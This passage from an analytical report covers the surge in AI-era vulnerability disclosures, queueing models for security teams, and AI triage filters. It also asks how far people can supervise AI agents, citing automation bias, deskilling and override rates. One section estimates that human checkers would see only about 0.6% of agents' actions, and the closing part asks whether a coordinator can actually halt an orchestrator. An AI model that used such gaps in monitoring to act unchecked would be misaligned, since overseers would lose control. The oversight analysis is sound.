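FIRST also argued that the surge mattered less than it seemed to, because the most dangerous flaws had hardly increased. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) explains that FIRST's forecasters compared all disclosures to rain and the dangerous ones to a flood. Gamblin, one of those forecasters, counted a flaw as urgent if attackers were known to be using it or if a standard scoring system put the chance of exploitation above 10%. Fewer than 1% of the flaws he expected from GitHub and VulnCheck in the rest of the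 year would qualify. Teams that maintain code should therefore expect roughly twice as much work, while teams that install patches on running systems could expect a steady load.

The argument was sound in June but is weaker now. CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 172 additions from January through July 2026, up from 152 in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November 2026 there were 152 additions, up from 72 in the same period of 2025. Newly exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Google figures in Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

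The number of exploited flaws is still growing much more slowly than the number of published ones. Dontje and Younan (2026), of Cisco's threat research unit Talos, found in *There's only so much code* that published flaws had risen 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws 37%. The catalog has gained about one flaw a day in 2026, which a small team could easily read, but it is hard to know which of the day's 316 published flaws will be exploited. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, notes that the catalog lags behind the attacks because CISA adds a flaw only after it has evidence that somebody used it. The catalog also counts each flaw once, however many organizations attackers break into with it.

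One update can fix many flaws, so the number of tasks need not rise as fast as the number of flaws. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already used one of them when the release came out. A hospital receives most of the fixes in one monthly update. It has to test that update and restart its computers, but it doesn't have to decide on each flaw separately.

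### More attacks and too few responders

On 24 November the NCSC also described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Like the attacks CISA described, these exploited familiar weaknesses, but the tools searched for them more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might not be. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, as Alexander Martin reports. If so, many organizations could reduce their analysts' workload most cheaply by preventing break-ins that the analysts would otherwise have to investigate.

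Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. It had received 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). These totals exclude financial and telecommunications companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

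Organizations that run short of people usually bring in outside help. Under ICS, crews come from other counties, and a company under attack hires an incident response firm. This works when emergencies are local, but attackers with a cheap tool can hit hundreds of companies in the same week. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes how Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks. The response firms he called for help were at capacity. One person's experience cannot show how widespread the shortage was, but it is what one would expect when many companies need the same specialists at once.

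### How a queue runs away

A team that looks only slightly busier than usual can be close to breaking down. Suppose it can clear 10 reports a day. If 8 arrive each day, a report takes half a day on average from arrival to completion. If 9.5 arrive, an increase of 19%, the average time quadruples to two days.

These figures come from a standard model in which reports arrive at random, the time needed to handle each one also varies randomly, and the team takes them in order. Let *c* be the number of reports the team can clear in a day, *a* the number that arrive, and *W* the average time in days that a report spends with the team. At a typical moment the team then has *a* × *W* reports on hand. A new report has to wait for all of these and then for its own turn, and each takes 1 ÷ *c* of a day, so

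*W* = (*a* × *W* + 1) ÷ *c*,

which rearranges to

*W* = 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*).

For a team that can clear 10 reports a day, this gives the following results.

| Reports arriving per day | Average time per report | Average number on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |

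At 12 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies. The team falls two reports further behind every day, so after a month it has 60 extra reports and a new one waits about six days. To solve this, the team needs permanently more capacity or fewer reports, not just a week of faster work.

Random variation causes the delay at 9.5 reports a day. If reports came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day, none would have to wait. But the team sits idle on some mornings and cannot use that time later, when five reports come at once. Delays in emergencies are likely to be worse than in the model, because a single attack can set off dozens of alerts within minutes. A small reserve helps more than managers might expect, since raising capacity from 10 to 11 reports a day would cut the average time at 9.5 arrivals from two days to 16 hours.

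A short surge can leave a team with little reserve facing a long-lasting backlog. An office that can handle 12 reports a day would be comfortable at Japan's September rate of about 10. Sixteen days at the October rate of 52 would leave it with about 640 unread reports. If arrivals then fell back to 10 a day, the office would reduce the backlog by only two reports a day and would need 320 days to clear it.

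### What an AI filter gains and misses

An AI filter could reduce how many reports reach people. In the earlier example, the team clears 10 reports a day and receives 12, and we can assume that one of the 12 is serious. If a filter rejects half the reports, six reach the team, and each takes a quarter of a day on average.

If the filter also rejects 5% of the serious reports, the team never sees about 18 of them a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A team without a filter that discarded two reports a day at random would lose about 61 serious ones a year. If it kept every report and read them in order, it would lose none, but after a year each new report would wait about 73 days, and attackers would have had time to use many of the flaws. The filter is clearly better than either. With enough people to clear 14 reports a day, each report would take half a day and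 no filter would hide any serious ones. But this would require 40% more staff, and the response firms' full schedules suggest that the people may not be available.

The filter's mistakes are hard to notice. If the team used some of its spare time to read one randomly chosen rejected report each day, it would find a mistake roughly three times a year, because only about one in 120 rejected reports is serious. If an update doubled the filter's error rate, the team might take years to confirm it from these checks alone. Regularly testing the filter on old reports of known importance would reveal such a change sooner, at least for kinds of flaw that the team has seen before.

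Ranking reports is often safer than rejecting them. A team that reads the top 10 of every 12 misses a serious report only if the software ranks it in the bottom sixth, while the filter rejects any serious report it places in the bottom half. But a team reading from a ranked list works at full capacity, so reports in the middle of the list may wait a long time.

Greater volume makes either method harder even when the number of dangerous flaws stays the same. Suppose 120 reports arrive each day, and still only one is serious. The filter now has to reject 95% of them to send the team six a day. If the stricter filter missed 20% of serious reports instead of 5%, the team would lose 73 a year instead of about 18. FIRST's finding that most of the new flaws are harmless is therefore only partly reassuring, because somebody or something still has to sort them.

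People can also write the sorting rule themselves. In June 2026 CISA directed federal agencies to set the repair deadline for each flaw by answering four questions: whether attackers can reach the affected system from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog of those already used in attacks, whether an attack can run fully automatically, and whether it would give the attacker partial or total control. In the worst case, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also recommends setting priorities by exposure and consequences rather than by severity scores alone. CISA's rule is easier to inspect than a trained filter, but it works only if the agency knows which of its systems are reachable from the internet.

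Since 26 October, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, has taken security reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. It still handles more severe reports privately, which limits coordinated disclosure to the flaws where secrecy matters most. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes most of the load from the few people who can see confidential reports. However, it also lets attackers read about the minor flaws.

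### How many AI agents one person can supervise

Under FEMA's span of control of one supervisor for every five subordinates, 1,000 AI agents would need 200 + 40 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 251 supervisors, or 502 to cover the whole day in 12-hour shifts. An agency that adopted AI because it was short of staff could not provide that many.

Even then, five AI agents might be too many for one supervisor. If each reported every minute, the supervisor would receive a report every 12 seconds, compared with every six minutes for the leader of five fire crews. But an agent that works alone all day and asks one question would hardly need its own supervisor.

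Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can look after at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the measure in 2003. If a robot can work for *N* minutes without attention and then needs *I* minutes of it, one person can look after at most (*N* + *I*) ÷ *I* robots. A robot that runs for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of attention allows a fan-out of 21. If it runs for only two minutes, the fan-out is 3. The formula assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. When several need it at once, some have to wait, so the practical number is lower.

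Experiments differ widely on how much work people can keep up with. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. Performance was significantly worse with 16. They also proposed that a supervisor's performance starts to decline when work fills more than about 70% of the available time. The queue formula is consistent with this. A team that can clear 10 reports a day and receives seven finishes each in a third of a day, and that time rises steeply as more reports arrive.

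Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger group, in military field exercises where one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. The commander's estimated workload exceeded the overload level only briefly. The main difference is that the swarm's commander gave a group of robots a mission, such as surveying a building, and the robots worked out their own movements, whereas the Navy personnel made decisions about individual missiles.

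If each first-line supervisor handled 12 agents, and supervisors above that level managed five people each, 1,000 agents would need 106 people. If each first-line supervisor handled 100, the total would fall to 13. Neither study involved AI agents that plan in ordinary language, which can raise a much wider variety of questions than a missile or a small drone can. The figures are therefore a rough guide to what is possible, and an agency would have to measure its own ratios.

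The number of people needed depends more on how many questions the agents ask than on how many agents there are. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents needs one three-minute decision per eight-hour shift. Nine people could handle those 50 hours of work while staying busy less than 70% of the time. If each agent needed a decision every half hour, the agency would need 143 people. Designers can reduce the number of questions by setting clear limits within which agents may act without asking, and by letting agents settle routine matters among themselves, as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did through a shared database.

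But fan-out doesn't account for agents that go wrong without asking anything. If each of the 1,000 agents took one action a minute, together they would take 480,000 in a shift. Nine more people, each checking one action a minute for 70% of the shift, would check 3,024 of them, or about 0.6%.

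## Whether a human coordinator still adds judgment

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can make an AI system's results worse. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of the 20 but also overturns 10 of the 980 correct ones. That leaves 14 of the system's errors and adds 10 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 24.

### The catch rate that makes review worthwhile

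If all errors cost the same, this reviewer has to catch more than 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or over 50%, to improve the result. More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct ones the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Better AI makes this condition harder to meet. If only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who caught all five but still overturned about 1% of the correct ones would raise the number of errors from 5 to about 10.

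The two kinds of error are rarely equally serious, though. Accepting a wrong recommendation to send burn patients to a hospital that cannot match blood could kill someone, while overturning a correct one might only mean a longer drive. But overturning a correct evacuation order may be far worse than accepting a needless one. The table gives the total harm in both situations, counting the less serious error as 1 and the more serious one as 5. The reviewer overturns 10 correct recommendations in every row except the first.

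| Wrong recommendations caught | Errors left | Cost if accepting a wrong one is worse | Cost if overturning a correct one is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 24 | 80 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 15 | 35 | 55 |

In the third column, catching three of the 20 is enough to justify the review. In the last column, even catching all 20 would not justify it, because the 10 wrongly overturned recommendations alone cause a loss of 50.

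A simulation of computer defense in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off. When analysts reviewed every alert instead of 12% of them, the chance of a false alarm leading to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the chance of detecting a real attack fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. If one event in 100 is an attack, full review avoids about 137 false alarms for each additional attack it misses. Full review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 137 false alarms, before counting the analysts' time. The simulation assumes that analysts correctly judge 90% of real attacks, so it shows the effect of imperfect review but doesn't measure how accurate real analysts are.

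### Whether people and AI do better together

To measure whether a human adds judgment, researchers have to compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

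The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird picture classification task with the same design, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

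Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong.

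*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

In over 95% of the 2024 comparisons, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a coordinator approving an AI's plan would. But most of the experiments involved one person and one short task with a known answer, and nobody had to reconcile a hospital's security policy with its clinical policy. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did separate parts of the work. That is a reason to have a coordinator handle particular functions instead of approving everything, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the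 improvement.

Hurricane forecasting is a closer comparison, because forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center turn the output of many models into one official forecast. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), their storm-track forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season ranked second, behind Google DeepMind's AI model but ahead of the corrected consensus, the blend of models forecasters rely on most. The forecasters had begun using AI models as guidance that season, after testing them (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, 2026). As of 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official forecast, in the Pacific as well as the Atlantic (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

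In 2025 nobody could have known beforehand which model would be most accurate, so second place was a respectable result for the forecasters. By 2026 they had better reason to trust DeepMind's model, and departing from it seems to have made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. These results are strong evidence about one part of the common picture. They have little bearing on priorities, because knowing where a storm will land is not enough to decide which town to evacuate first.

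### An AI that chose experiments better than experts

Coordinators also must decide what to find out next, such as whether to send a drone to the ridge or call the blood laboratory. *TasteVal*, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests a similar skill in AI research. It gave AI models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. All participants had the same limit of 40 hours on one powerful chip.

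Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments, so the study does not show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have done better than Opus 5.5 alone.

The AI's advantage depended partly on a clear score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the score. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements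 smaller than that, whereas one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, which could be mistaken.

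An emergency resembles the version of TasteVal without a score, since a coordinator gets no running total of lives saved. The coordinator also cannot repeat the response with a different plan, and has to work with other agencies in real time, which none of the eight problems required. TasteVal is a good reason to doubt that investigation must remain a human skill, but it is weak evidence that an AI could coordinate the response to a wildfire.

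### When reviewers accept bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The most useful experiment for security work is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of the company's own product. In it, 167 security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious, some with an AI agent's verdicts and explanations and others without them. Bono planted errors among the verdicts, marking some malicious emails as harmless and some harmless ones as malicious.

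When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. They were not significantly more likely to accept its false alarms. The analysts therefore checked the agent's warnings better than its all-clears, which is worrying for a coordinator whose software reports no problems.

But the AI's advice also prevented mistakes. Analysts who saw it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails the agent had cleared, compared with 35% for analysts working alone. Each analyst's queue had 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious. At these rates, an analyst reviewing them with the agent's advice would catch the malicious one about half the time and wrongly flag 2.7 harmless ones on average, or roughly five false flags per catch. The study's pay scheme gave four times as many points for identifying a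 malicious email as for identifying a harmless one. By that measure the review does slightly more harm than good, which fits Bono's recommendation to leave cleared emails alone. A hospital that gives more weight to preventing a break-in than the pay scheme does could reasonably decide otherwise.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support in a setting closer to an emergency. Thirty-five clinicians watched videos of simulated injured children and had limited time to decide who needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI sometimes only summarized the patient's information and sometimes added a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. When the AI added a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference.

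These clinicians rarely switched to a wrong answer on bad advice. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to the wrong answer in two, though in six others they made their first choice after seeing the advice and got it wrong. They often decided early, and in about a third of the cases meant to include a recommendation, they moved on before it appeared. A real coordinator would probably also move on before a late briefing arrived. However, the experiment involved one patient at a time, with no competing agencies and no chance to ask for more information.

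Training may help people resist bad advice without making them better at using good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft in seven or ten seconds, then reconsidered after receiving advice. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for young people with some university education. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The cadets' training may plausibly explain the difference, but the groups took the test three years apart and differed in other ways. Refusing to switch may also reflect confidence in one's first answer more than distrust of AI.

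Other results suggest that the bias varies with the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it among experts doing their usual work than among paid online workers with little reason to be careful. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put its frequency at about 7%. Time pressure did not raise that figure, possibly because the sample was too small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. A coordinator who must fill in three forms to override a plan, but can approve it with one click, is likely to approve more bad plans.

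### Whether the skill survives

Reviewers can catch errors only if they could have done the work themselves, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which they found at least one growth of this kind fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers only compared two periods, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

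In a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the doctors used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A modest decline is still possible, and the trial counted growths differently from the Polish study. Given both studies, skill loss remains possible but unproven.

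Neither is much like coordination. Finding a growth is a visual skill, and these doctors practiced it many times a month. A hospital manager may go years between major emergencies, and would get even less practice if software handled the small ones. That could make the loss of skill worse, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### When the coordinator's picture is an AI summary

A coordinator who reads only an AI's summary cannot catch an error if the summary omits the facts that would reveal it. For example, the hospital's coordinator might read, correctly, that one workstation is isolated and that forty units of blood are on the way. If the summary omits that the workstation is used to match blood, a plan to bring in casualties will look sensible.

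In the opening example, the reviewer had to catch more than 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations. If 12 of the 20 result from facts that are also missing from the summary, the reviewer can catch at most eight. More time, training or skepticism will not raise that limit, although a reviewer who happens to know an unrecorded fact may still notice an error.

In a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents, summaries written by AI alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe that study in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They spent 14 months in a university's security operations center, where staff investigate alerts about possible attacks. They built an AI assistant that gathered the evidence and drafted a report on each alert. Before the assistant, they write, "the analyst was the integration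 layer," copying information from one system to the next.

One remedy is to let the coordinator see and hear the original reports. Analysts at the university were unwilling to rely on the assistant's written account of what other tools had found, even when it was correct. They used the assistant much more after it began attaching screenshots from those tools, and they kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later reports. This is evidence that people want to see the source, but there is no direct evidence that the screenshots made their decisions more accurate, and the assistant still chose which sources to look at. A phone call from the laboratory would not depend on the assistant's choice, but its effect on a coordinator who also has an AI summary is untested.

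A second summary could help if it came from a different model with its own sources of information, since copies of one model tend to share mistakes. The coordinator would then investigate any disagreements between the summaries. The idea is sensible but has no direct evidence behind it. Hurricane forecasting supports it only partly, because a blend of several models was long the standard guidance, but a single better model has now outperformed the blend.

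There is better evidence that planted errors expose weaknesses than that they correct them. Bono's false verdicts revealed a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for months in ordinary work. His study did not examine whether analysts who expect planted errors become more careful, or whether any improvement lasts. A planted error in a real emergency could reach an ambulance crew, so it is safer to plant errors in exercises.

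Drills without AI would show, before an outage, whether staff can still build a common picture from radio calls and maps. The colonoscopy studies give a reason to check, but neither tested whether practice prevents a loss of skill.

### Telling control from a formality

The simplest measure is how often the coordinator overrides the AI. At the university's security center, analysts removed the assistant's recommended action in 34 of 108 cases, so they were clearly doing more than approving its reports. But a high rate doesn't show whether the overrides were good judgment or needless interference, and a rate near zero can mean either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading its reports.

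An agency therefore also has to know how often overrides prove right. In the opening example, 6 of 16 did, or 37.5%. As with the trigger for a preapproved action, the threshold depends on the harm from each kind of error. Overrides do more good than harm when the share that prove right exceeds *K* ÷ (*H* + *K*), where *K* is the harm from overturning a correct recommendation and *H* the harm from accepting a wrong one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and this reviewer falls below it. If accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%, and the same reviewer is well above it. Sixteen cases are too few to be sure, however, because the reviewer's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 61%. Agencies would need to pool results over several years or share them with each other.

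It can also be hard to tell which side was right. In seven of the university's cases, the assistant labeled an alert malicious and the analyst labeled it harmless. Banstola and colleagues considered one a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgment. Experts who review such cases should not know which label came from the assistant.

Overrides don't measure the errors a reviewer let through. In the opening example, 14 of the 984 accepted recommendations are wrong, so random checks would find them slowly, as with an AI filter's mistakes. Planting errors in exercises would measure the catch rate much faster. The agency should also give some staff the same cases without the AI's advice, as Bono did. If reviewers with the advice miss 46% of errors, that would suggest the advice hurts when people working alone miss 17%, and helps when they miss 60%.

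The National Hurricane Center already makes the most demanding comparison, between its own forecasts and those of the models available at the time. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) explains that the center publishes the accuracy and biases of both every year. An emergency agency could record the AI's recommendation before anyone changes it, then the coordinator's decision and the outcome. A forecast doesn't change a storm's track, but an evacuation changes what happens next, so for such decisions the agency would have to replay past emergencies and have people, AI and the two together work through the same reports.

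A coordinator must also be able to stop the system in practice. To test this during an exercise, someone could order an orchestrator to cancel a blood delivery and time how long the last driver takes to turn around. If the blood arrives first, the coordinator's approval was a formality, even if their judgment was good.
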